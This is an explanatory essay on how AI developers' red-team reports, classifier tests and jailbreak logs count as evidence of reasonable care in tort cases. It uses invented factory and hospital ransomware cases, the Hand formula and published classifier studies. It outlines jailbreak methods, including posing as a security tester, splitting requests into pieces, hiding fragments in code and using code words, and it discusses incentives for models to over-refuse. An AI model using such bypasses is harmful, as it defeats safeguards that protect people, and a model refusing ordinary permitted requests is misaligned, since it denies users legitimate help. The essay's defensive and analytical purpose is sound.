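# Records of AI misuse safeguards as evidence of reasonable care in liability disputes

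## How courts judge whether an AI developer took enough care

Companies that develop AI models try to stop people from using the models to do harm, and they keep records of this work, such as test results, lists of tricks that got past a model's defenses, and notes on what they fixed and when. If someone uses a model to hurt another person, these records can become evidence in court, and both sides may want to use them.

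In an invented case, a man asks an AI model for a program that will spread through a factory's network and override the controls on its machines. The model refuses, but he gets the program by posing as a security tester and asking for it in small pieces. He uses it, and a press closes on a worker's hand. The man has no money, so the worker sues the company that developed the model. The company's files contain a report by testers who tried the same story eight months earlier and found that it often worked, an engineer's estimate of what a fix would cost, and a log of a partial fix. The company's lawyers will present these records as evidence that it looked for weaknesses and addressed them, while the worker's lawyers will present them as proof that it knew about this weakness.

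A misuse safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from using an AI model to cause harm, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, monitoring accounts or banning users. The man's story is a jailbreak, an input or technique that gets past a model's safeguards. The testers were red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model do what it should refuse.

In the United States the worker's claim falls under tort law, the law that lets injured people sue for compensation. Judges made most of it, and each state has its own version. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe a similar case, in which a company releases a model without reasonably effective safeguards and a criminal uses it to build a computer worm he could not have built otherwise. They think the company would plausibly be liable under existing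 law, but that some courts would refuse to hear the suit.

### Duty, breach, causation and damage

The worker's most obvious claim is negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. Reasonable care is the care a sensible developer would take in the circumstances. She has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered damage of a kind the law compensates.

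The safeguard records matter most at breach, because they show what the company knew, what it tried and what it left undone. They have little to do with damage, which she proves with hospital bills and lost wages. Duty is normally a question for the judge, who answers it for a whole class of cases and has no need to read one company's test reports to do so. Breach usually goes to the jury. (In England, where juries have nearly vanished from civil trials, a judge decides both.)

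Causation has two parts. The factual part is whether the injury would have happened without the company's carelessness, and the records can help either side. Chat logs may show that the model wrote the program, or that the man found most of it elsewhere. Tests may show that the missing fix would have stopped him, or that he would have got through anyway, in which case the company's carelessness made no difference. The other part, which lawyers call proximate cause or scope of liability, is whether the injury is closely enough connected to the carelessness for the company to be liable. The man's own crime makes this part harder for the worker to establish.

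### The Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from a shipping accident. On January 4, 1944, men from a tug were shifting lines among barges moored in New York harbor when six of the barges broke loose. One of them, the Anna C, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in her, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Her bargee, the man employed to look after her, had left at five the previous afternoon and was still away twenty-one hours later. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was at fault for leaving her unattended. Hand made the answer depend on three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

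B < P × L.

Hand thought it fair to require a bargee aboard during working hours because barges were constantly moving about in a crowded wartime harbor. But he counted the bargee's confinement as part of the burden, along with his wages, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison".

Some made-up figures show how this would work for the factory. Suppose a filter that catches the security-tester story costs $2 million a year, counting the honest security testers it would turn away. If the company reasonably puts the yearly chance of a serious attack by this route at 1 in 1,000, and the loss at $500 million, then P × L is $500,000 and the law does not require the filter. Now the red team reports that the story works on most attempts, and the estimate rises to 1 in 50. P × L becomes $10 million. Even a filter that stopped only half of such attacks would save $5 million in expected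 losses for $2 million, so leaving it out looks careless. (The half matters. The sensible comparison is between the burden and the part of the risk that the precaution would remove.)

Red-team reports bear on the probability of harm (P), tests of what the model can help with bear on its gravity (L), and engineering estimates and counts of wrongly refused users bear on the burden of safeguards (B). P is the least certain of the three, because a red team can measure how often a trick works once somebody tries it but cannot measure how many people will try. Jurors ask what a reasonably prudent person would have done, and are not expected to multiply P by L. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) lists much the same considerations: foreseeable risks, the gravity of the potential harm and the burden of safeguards. A company cannot keep P low by declining to test, because courts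 also consider what a careful developer would have found out.

Hand's opinion is also useful on factual cause. The court did not blame the missing bargee for the breakaway, since the men handling the lines would have ignored his protests. But if he had been aboard, he would have noticed the leak and called the nearby tugs, which had pumps and could have kept the Anna C afloat. The barge's owner therefore recovered full damages for the collision but only two thirds for the sinking. The injured worker could similarly argue that even if no filter would have stopped the man's first successful request, somebody monitoring for suspicious accounts could have cut him off before he had the whole program.

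### When somebody else did the harm

Judges once tended to treat the last wrongdoer as the only cause that counted. On that view, the man's crime would end the worker's case against the company. Courts now usually ask whether the wrongdoing was foreseeable. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of case law called Restatements, which courts often follow but need not. According to Open Casebook, under the Second Restatement a crime does not relieve a negligent defendant of liability if it was a foreseeable consequence of the negligence, or if the likelihood of such a crime is what made the conduct negligent. The Third Restatement drops the term "superseding cause", which meant an event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability, but its results are much the same.

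States differ on when a third party's act breaks the chain of causation. A Colorado appeals court held, as the Colorado Supreme Court (2024) recounts, that even an intentional crime does not break the chain if the crime was foreseeable and the harm was among the risks to be expected from the defendant's conduct. The Connecticut Supreme Court (2019) kept the doctrine of superseding cause for unforeseeable crimes and intentional wrongs, though it had abolished the doctrine where the third party was merely negligent. In California, superseding cause is a defense, and the state's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense*, covers third-party conduct.

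Under a foreseeability test, red-team reports can weaken the company's defense, because it can hardly argue that a jailbreak was unforeseeable after paying people to attempt it. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly argue that many AI companies' public acknowledgments that serious misuse is possible will tend to show that they foresaw it. If the worker wins on this basis, the man is still at fault, and the jury may divide the damages between him and the company by percentage.

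But foreseeability may not be enough to make a developer liable. In *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) argue that the Third Restatement misdescribes what courts do. Its section 7 starts from a general duty of reasonable care for anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, and other sections extend this to the risk that someone else will do wrong. Together, they say, these rules treat "negligent enabling" as ordinary negligence, which courts have repeatedly refused to do. New York's highest court rejected negligent-marketing claims by shooting victims against gun makers in 2001, and the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a related nuisance claim in 2004. A federal appeals court dismissed a suit against a fertilizer manufacturer over a terrorist bombing, finding neither duty nor proximate cause. Phone makers are not liable for distracted drivers, nor are banks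 liable for bad drivers whose cars they finance. Canada's Supreme Court likewise declined in 2006 to hold the hosts of a private party responsible for a guest who drank and drove.

There are exceptions, and they turn on control or a special relationship. In *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case, the court required psychotherapists to take steps to warn a person whom their patient had targeted. A person who lends a car or a gun to someone known to be unfit to use it can be liable for negligent entrustment. Most states that have considered the question do not extend this to an outright sale, because, as Goldberg and Zipursky explain it, the duty comes from continuing power over the thing. (Vermont is an outlier. Its high court let an injured passenger sue a great-aunt who had paid for a car for a grandnephew she knew to be unlicensed, and the dealer who sold it.)

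An AI company that runs its model on its own servers can watch users, refuse them and close their accounts, so it is more like the lender of a car than the dealer. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download has given up most of that power. This is only an analogy, and the 2009 article predates these products, but plaintiffs are already trying it. Negligent entrustment is the first of five claims in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), ahead of negligence and the product claims. If this argument succeeds, a company's monitoring records would help establish that it had a duty, as well as whether it met that duty.

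California's Civil Code sets a default duty of reasonable care on all persons and entities, as Groban (2026) describes it for the state's supreme court in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*. A default can have exceptions, however, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to diverge over AI as they have over guns. If the judge finds no duty, the case can end on the written complaint alone, before the company has handed over any test reports and without anyone weighing whether its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting partly on the ground that it had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

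### Defective products and strict liability

The worker may also claim that the model is a defective product. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, like a cracked axle in one car out of thousands. A design defect is a flaw in the design, which plaintiffs often show by pointing to a safer design that was feasible. A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a risk they needed to know about. Manufacturing defects should be rare in AI because users of the same version get the same model, though a server that ran for a day with its filter switched off by mistake might come close. Design and warning claims are more likely, and safeguard records are relevant to both. A red-team report that recommends a filter comes close to describing the safer design a plaintiff would point to. Failure to warn depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, as a federal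 judge noted in a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, according to the Daily Journal.

People often call product liability "strict", meaning that a plaintiff does not have to prove the defendant was careless. This fits manufacturing defects well, since a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a cracked axle even if it inspected the axle carefully. For design and warnings, many states apply tests closer to negligence. Where liability is strict, safeguard records are much less useful to the company because showing care does not defeat the claim, but the plaintiff can still use them to prove the defect.

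The law is unsettled on whether an AI model counts as a product. American courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly counts software as a product.

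Strict liability also applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that AI development could conceivably be added to these activities, but courts are reluctant to add new ones. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of those colleagues, has since defended negligence as the main basis for developers' liability. In a 2026 abstract published by The ALI Adviser, he argues that only negligence is broad enough to cover cases like a stolen model, or a sound model given to the wrong customer.

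### Four effects a record can have

The records are normally evidence for the jury to weigh. The jury hears about the red-team report and the partial fix and decides how much weight to give them. Meeting a regulator's requirements also normally helps the company's case without deciding it.

A legislature can give records more force, for example by creating a rebuttable presumption, which is a conclusion the court must accept until the other side disproves it. If a statute presumed that a developer with certified test records had taken reasonable care, the worker would have to bring evidence that it had not. Presumptions can also work against the company. A Rhode Island bill described by AI Frontiers would have courts presume that an AI system had whatever state of mind a tort requires. Under the European directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if the maker fails to obey an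 order to disclose relevant evidence.

The company bears the burden of proving an affirmative defense. If it proves the required additional fact, for instance that it followed an approved testing standard, it escapes some or all liability even though the worker has proved every element of her claim. Superseding cause is an affirmative defense in California.

Immunity is the strongest protection, because it bars the claim itself and can spare the company a trial. The best-known example is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Immunity can also be conditional. A California bill, SB 813, proposed a shield for AI developers that comply with third-party standards. When immunity is conditional, the court decides whether the company met the conditions, and it may never consider whether the filter was good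 enough to stop the man at the factory.

### Discovery and privilege

After she sues, the worker gets the company's files through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Courts can order it early. In a 2026 stalking case, a California judge gave OpenAI a deadline to turn over a user's chat logs to the plaintiff's lawyers, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports. Continental European courts generally order much narrower disclosure, so a plaintiff in Germany or France may see far less of what a developer knew.

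Privilege keeps certain communications out of discovery, chiefly confidential ones between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. A related American rule gives qualified protection to documents prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. A red-team report that engineers wrote to fix the model does not become privileged just because someone sent a copy to the legal department.

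## What red-team reports, classifier tests and jailbreak logs can show

Suppose the injured worker's lawyers now have the company's files. Most of what they need is in the red-team reports, the classifier test results, and the log of how the company dealt with jailbreaks. (A classifier is a separate model that reads prompts or answers and flags or blocks the harmful ones, as the filter in the factory story would.) All of these records are easy to misread, usually because the reader forgets which version of the product the testers had or how many times an attacker can try.

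### Red-team reports

A red-team report means little unless it states who the testers were, what access they had, how many hours they worked and what counted as success. A useful report also lists what they found and what the company then fixed.

What a red-team report can show depends on whether the testers worked with a model that had safeguards, because developers use "red-teaming" for two exercises. In a capability test, experts work with a model that has no safeguards to find out how much harm it could help with. In a safeguard test, people try to get past the safeguards. Anthropic ran capability tests for the June 2026 system card of its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. (A system card is the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Mythos and Fable are the same model, but Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards.) In one test, seven chemists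 with doctorates used an earlier version of the model without safeguards, three used only the internet, and outside experts graded the results. A jury can use a test like this to help judge the gravity of the harm, but not the quality of the safeguards, because the tested model had none.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a good example of a safeguard test. Anthropic invited 405 people, some of them experienced red-teamers, to attack a model that had one classifier on its prompts and another on its answers. The testers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across most harmful requests of a given kind. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, and nobody got more than six answers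 with about the same detail.

The researchers estimated the red-teaming hours from usage logs at 4,720, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000" in the paper's summary is a cautious figure that reflects the low end of that interval.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first. The classifier had worked, but a programming error in the software around it let testers receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

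Those testers worked on a prototype that refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. The researchers then trained improved classifiers with new rules about chemical weapons and measured them with automated tests. The new system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts it had not seen in training, against 14% for the model without classifiers, and it refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic. The human red-teaming result and the 0.38% figure therefore come from different systems, and a defense lawyer who presents them as results for a single product would be misdescribing the evidence.

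A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) returned to the two-classifier design, now set to refuse only 0.1% of a public sample of ordinary chats. Some testers got through by scattering pieces of a request through a block of computer code and having the model reassemble them. Others had the model answer in harmless-sounding code names. Four of their jailbreaks got every question answered at half the detail of an unguarded model, after an average of 27 hours' work. The earlier finding of no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours did not hold for this more permissive version of the design.

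The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its prompt, then changed the system twice more to reduce the compute it needed. They defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions, with each of those answers scoring at least half as high for detail as the unguarded model's.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Real traffic refused |
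|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system's figure rests on a single vulnerability, so its nearly fourfold advantage over the first system is uncertain. If the final system were as weak as the first, testers would find an average of 3.7 such vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation assumes that queries are independent, but testers build on their earlier attempts, so the evidence is weaker than the calculation suggests. The final system is probably better, but the evidence is too weak for a lawyer to tell a jury that it is four times better.

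A paper's main finding can also depend on how it defines success. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of queries in a field, while Cunningham and colleagues give the definition as "a majority". However, when Cunningham and colleagues report that no one found a universal jailbreak in the final system, they mean one that works on all eight questions. The one high-risk vulnerability produced answers to at least six. A plaintiff's expert could reasonably call that a universal jailbreak by the paper's own definition.

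A test's result also depends partly on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty program got all eight answers out of the third system in the table. However, Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

For the launch of Fable 5, a public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media. It produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked only on a specific task. People tend to hear "none" as "impossible", and there is a simple way to correct for this. Suppose testers make 1,000 tries and none works. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)^1000. Setting that chance at 5% and solving gives

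p ≈ 3 / 1,000 = 0.3%.

If a thousand jailbreak attempts all fail, the test rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, the next thousand attempts would almost certainly include a success. The bound assumes that the attempts are independent, have the same chance of success, and resemble future attacks. If ten testers each spent a hundred attempts on variations of one idea, the test is closer to ten independent attempts than to a thousand, and the bound for ten is about 26%.

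The same calculation applies to hours of testing. If people find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, finding none in 1,000 hours is still compatible with a rate of about one every 330 hours, which is an afternoon's work for a hundred attackers.

Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Disputes like this are hard to settle unless the company wrote down its definition of a jailbreak before testing began.

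### Classifier tests

A classifier's detection rate is the share of harmful requests it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests it flags. The classifier scores each exchange, and the developer chooses the score above which it blocks. Lowering that cutoff raises both rates. A detection rate is therefore useless on its own, since a classifier that blocks everything catches 100% of attacks. A real improvement raises the detection rate and lowers the false-alarm rate. OpenAI reports this kind of improvement for its GPT-6 Astra model, which it says handles unsafe requests more safely than the previous model and makes fewer unnecessary refusals.

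Take a developer that runs 1,000 attack prompts through its classifier and blocks 970. The miss rate is 3%. A different sample of 1,000 prompts would have given a slightly different figure, and the usual formula for this kind of error,

1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) ≈ 1.1 percentage points,

gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 4%. The interval covers only the luck of the draw. If the test prompts came from last year's jailbreaks and the attackers have new ones, the true rate could be anywhere.

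A 3% miss rate sounds safe until someone tries more than once. The chance that at least one of fifty independent tries gets through is

1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 78%.

At the ends of the interval, miss rates of 2% and 4%, the chance that at least one of fifty tries gets through is 64% and 87%. These figures assume that each try is independent and has the same chance of success. A user who pastes the same blocked prompt fifty times may gain nothing, because the classifier will probably give it much the same score each time, while one who studies each refusal and changes approach may do better than the 78% calculated for a 3% miss rate. If the company closes the user's account after ten tries and the user cannot open another, the chance falls to 26%. Judging how much protection a 97% classifier gives therefore requires knowing what the company does about repeated attempts.

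Some published tests measure how often whole attack campaigns succeed, rather than single prompts. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns and could "rewind" whenever the model blocked it. SC Media reports that the attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. That result is more impressive than a 5.4% miss rate on single prompts, although Anthropic added that the tasks were mostly simple and unlike real use.

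Testing a classifier on a fixed set of old jailbreaks makes it look better than it is, because no attacker is adapting to it. For part of their work, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Their best linear probe, a classifier that takes little compute and reads the main model's internal activity, missed about 1.4% of the attacks. They also blended pairs of classifiers and chose the blend that did best on the same exchanges they used to score it. This makes the result look a little better than it should, though they report that an equal blend of the probe and one small classifier did almost as well. An opposing expert who reads the methods will quickly find problems like these.

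Most developers stack several safeguards, but multiplying their miss rates understates the combined miss rate if the safeguards tend to miss the same attacks. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model itself, and classifiers are a further layer. If a hypothetical classifier missed 3% of attacks and the model missed 8.5%, only about 0.26% would get past both, provided the two failed independently. But a disguise that gets past the model will often get past the classifier too. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of a probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, and their final system combines a probe with a classifier.

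Intuition is least reliable about false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are attacks, and the classifier catches 97% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It flags 97 attacks and about 50,000 harmless conversations, so about 1 in 500 flagged conversations is an attack. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, about 1 in 50 would be. This calculation assumes that both rates hold on real traffic and that the number of attacks is known, but in practice nobody knows that number.

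At five minutes a flag, reviewing the 50,000 flags would take roughly 4,200 hours, or two people's work for a year. That work is part of the burden, B, in the Hand formula. A single flag is also poor evidence about anyone, which weakens the argument that the system flagged someone and the company did nothing. Several flags on one account are better evidence, though an honest security researcher may set off the classifier every day.

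Developers' published figures can also be misread. Anthropic wrote in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that its safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, that figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a false-alarm rate. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% of traffic their final system flags with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. But their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the changes they describe.

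Coverage is the share of harmful requests, topics, languages and product versions that a safeguard has been shown to handle. Anthropic has published a long list of the topics that Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and should not block. They are supposed to block all requests for ransomware, for worms and for tampering with physical machinery, so the factory attacker's request would fall into two blocked categories. They also block riskier work that security professionals do every day, such as writing code that exploits a flaw, until the company has better ways to limit it to known good actors. The classifiers do not cover fraud and scams without malware, so the company could not use a good cyber detection rate to answer a claim by the victim of a romance scam.

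Poor detection in some languages is easier to overlook. Sharma and colleagues used translation to vary their training examples, which should help, but measuring the detection rate for Turkish requires tests in Turkish. If a classifier catches 97% of attacks in English and 60% in other languages, and a fifth of attacks are in other languages, its overall rate is about 90%. Attackers who notice the difference will switch to the languages with lower detection rates.

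Product versions change quickly, so a test from June is weak evidence of what a user encountered in August unless someone ran it again. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, suspended it, and brought it back on July 1 with a new cyber classifier. On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's testing. Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, the date of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and Fable 5.2 on November 9, with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

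The same version can also behave differently across products. According to the June system card, when a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Software that calls the model directly gets a refusal and a reason, unless its developers have set up a fallback. So a log may show that the classifier worked even though the user still got an answer from a weaker model with weaker defenses.

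### Jailbreak logs

A good jailbreak log lets an outsider reconstruct each episode. It records the date someone reported the bypass, the severity staff assigned, the dates they confirmed and fixed it, the result of any retest, and the accounts they closed or referred to the police. In court, the log is mainly useful as evidence of knowledge, since a dated entry shows that the company knew about a specific vulnerability from that date.

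Fable 5's suspension shows which of these facts a developer will publish. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and a second model on June 12, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms in routine coding. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on June 30.

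This is unusually detailed for a public post, but a court would want more. Anthropic gives the date of the government's order and the date service returned, but not the date of Amazon's report or the day the new classifier was ready, so readers can't calculate how long the fix took. It also doesn't give the number of trials behind the 99%, so they can't calculate a confidence interval. The 99% applies to "the specific technique" in the report. A log should record separately whether the reported prompt still works and whether variations on it do.

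A jailbreak that was fixed in one model can also work again in the next. OpenAI describes regression testing for GPT-6 Astra, which means running jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against the new model to see whether any work again. If a jailbreak that a company had fixed worked again in its next model and someone was hurt as a result, the first thing to look for in the company's files would be a record of regression testing.

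Severity ratings for jailbreaks are new, and Anthropic has been drafting a scale from 0 to 4 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Staff score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different attacks it helps with, how easily it can be turned into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. The total gives a provisional level, which staff may raise but never lower. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, staff rate it 0 and don't score it further.

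Under that last rule, a jailbreak's rating can fall over time, which Anthropic illustrates with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, assuming no other tool could, would rate as serious. The same jailbreak rates 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. The score for gain over existing tools is close to the legal question of factual cause. Anthropic argued along these lines in the June episode, reporting that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The argument is open to challenge in court because the existence of other capable tools does not prove that this attacker would have found them, and because the company making the argument also does the scoring.

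Anthropic promises to start introducing preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Once a company has made such a promise, plaintiffs can compare it with the company's jailbreak log.

### Official guidance and the safety case

In Britain the main guidance is *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and their safeguards. It has five steps for developers. The first is to state what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and in which scenario, and the second is to describe the safeguards. The next two are to gather and assess evidence about them, including after release, and the last is to combine everything into one argument. The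 first step would help a court most, because it provides a written requirement to measure the developer's tests against, such as "a lone amateur must not be able to get working ransomware from this model".

The American counterpart, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) (AI 800-1), is still a draft, and its practices are voluntary. It comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, which took comments on this second draft until March 15, 2025. The practices cover working out who might misuse a model, testing, release, monitoring, response and disclosure, according to the summary in TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). A plaintiff's expert could use the draft as a checklist, and the defense would answer that nobody has to follow it.

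A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which UK AISI staff helped write, presents one for a hypothetical developer. The developer's red team measures how long it takes to get around the safeguards, rather than simply passing or failing them. Each tester works through a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number answered against the hours spent. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the curve. Suppose a tester gets six of ten requests answered in 40 hours and would have lost four accounts in that time. If each new account takes five hours to get, the developer counts the six answers as taking 60 hours.

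The developer then estimates how many amateurs would put in that much time, and compares the resulting harm with the harm expected without the model. If the difference exceeds a preset limit, the developer does not release the model. The red team keeps working after release, and the developer has to act before the estimate crosses the limit. The developer retrains its models on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. It suspends accounts that keep making suspicious requests, then warns and bans them, and a human reviews the worst cases and reports them to the authorities.

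This produces an estimate of expected harm, which is closer to what the Hand formula requires than a bare detection rate is. The estimate depends on several assumptions, which Clymer and colleagues set out as separate claims. The test requests have to resemble real ones, the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in the product, and the testers have to be better at evading safeguards than the amateurs they stand in for. An amateur here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The example also needs a separate argument that the model poses no such risk through anyone else, so a developer cannot apply the amateur estimate to professional criminals. Expert judgment supplies several of the inputs, and opposing experts will supply different ones.

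### An invented case: ransomware at a hospital group

In another invented case, a developer runs a public model behind a classifier that blocked 970 of 1,000 English-language attack prompts in testing. Someone reports a bypass on day 0, and the developer's staff confirm on day 3 that it works. On day 17 a user exploits it to make ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay, and the attack costs a hospital group $40 million. The developer fixes the bypass on day 24. A stricter stopgap filter, which would have turned away many honest users until the fix was ready, would have cost the developer $2 million.

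The 97% figure is weaker evidence about this attack than it seems, because it is an average across the attack prompts in the test, and from day 3 the developer knew of a technique that worked much better than average. If the attacker had that technique, the relevant number is how often it worked when staff tried it. The 97% figure does not apply if the attacker wrote in German.

The attack came fourteen days after the developer confirmed the bypass and seven days before the fix. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer would have retrained its models about fourteen times in those fourteen days. Their example also assumes that a developer can bring a rising risk back under control within a month. The 24 days here fall within that limit, but they call the month an arbitrary stand-in, so it is a poor benchmark for the defense.

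On day 3 the developer had to decide whether to spend the $2 million. If it expected an attack to cost about $40 million, the stopgap was worth the money as long as it would cut the chance of one before the fix by more than

$2 million / $40 million = 5 percentage points.

If the stopgap would have stopped only half of such attacks, the chance of an attack had to be above 10% to justify using it. This calculation counts at most one attack and uses a loss that the developer could only have guessed at on day 3. The 1,000 test prompts can't be used to estimate the chance of an attack, but the developer could have got a better idea of it by searching its traffic on day 3 for accounts already using the bypass.

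## The view that safeguard records are ordinary evidence for a court to weigh

One view is that courts need no special rule for safeguard records, and that no statute should fix in advance how much any of them counts. The hospital group and the developer would both show the jury the 97% test result, the report of the bypass and the dates in the log, and the jury would decide whether a sensible developer would have acted sooner.

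Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes the fullest case for relying on negligence in this way. He values negligence for its breadth and because it takes account of the good a model does. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. Under general strict liability, the developer would owe the stolen money simply because it released the model. A developer that pays for every harm but collects only part of the benefit has reason to make its model refuse too much. It might, for example, make the model avoid questions about safe doses of a common medicine, although most people who ask have a good reason. Under negligence, the developer is liable only if answering was unjustified.

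Some defenders of strict liability want the government to subsidize developers to make up for this. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy leaves a developer with the same reason to refuse any particular risky request. His argument also explains why the number of users wrongly refused, which is part of the burden B in the Hand formula, matters in a negligence trial but would be no defense under strict liability.

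Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence works better when the harm could exceed everything the developer owns. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and leave a 1% chance of it. Advanced measures cost $50 million and leave 0.5%, and comprehensive ones cost $200 million and leave 0.1%. Under strict liability the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so moving from basic to advanced measures saves it only

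(1% − 0.5%) × $5 billion = $25 million,

for an extra $40 million. It stays with the basic measures, though the move would spare the public $1 billion in expected harm. Under negligence, a court might accept the advanced measures as reasonable care and excuse the developer altogether. That is worth 1% × $5 billion = $50 million to it, which is more than the extra $40 million.

Ramakrishnan's figures don't support his claim that negligence gives this developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive measures too. Those measures cost $190 million more than the basic ones, and escaping liability is still worth only $50 million, so on money alone the developer would adopt only the basic ones. He accepts that liability can't deal adequately with harms this large, and he wants government or independent experts to check developers' safety work before anyone is hurt.

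The incentive is stronger for smaller harms, and it works through the records. A company's lawyer can tell its managers that good testing and prompt fixes will help in court. Plaintiffs also have a reason to investigate what the company knew and which precautions it rejected. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private lawsuits have helped to start car recalls in this way.

### Industry custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

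A developer's lawyers will often argue that its safeguards were as good as other developers'. Lawyers call the normal practice of a trade its custom, and courts admit it as evidence because a precaution that everyone takes is probably affordable, and one that nobody takes may be impractical. But custom does not decide whether the developer's care was reasonable. The leading case is another Learned Hand opinion about tugs and barges.

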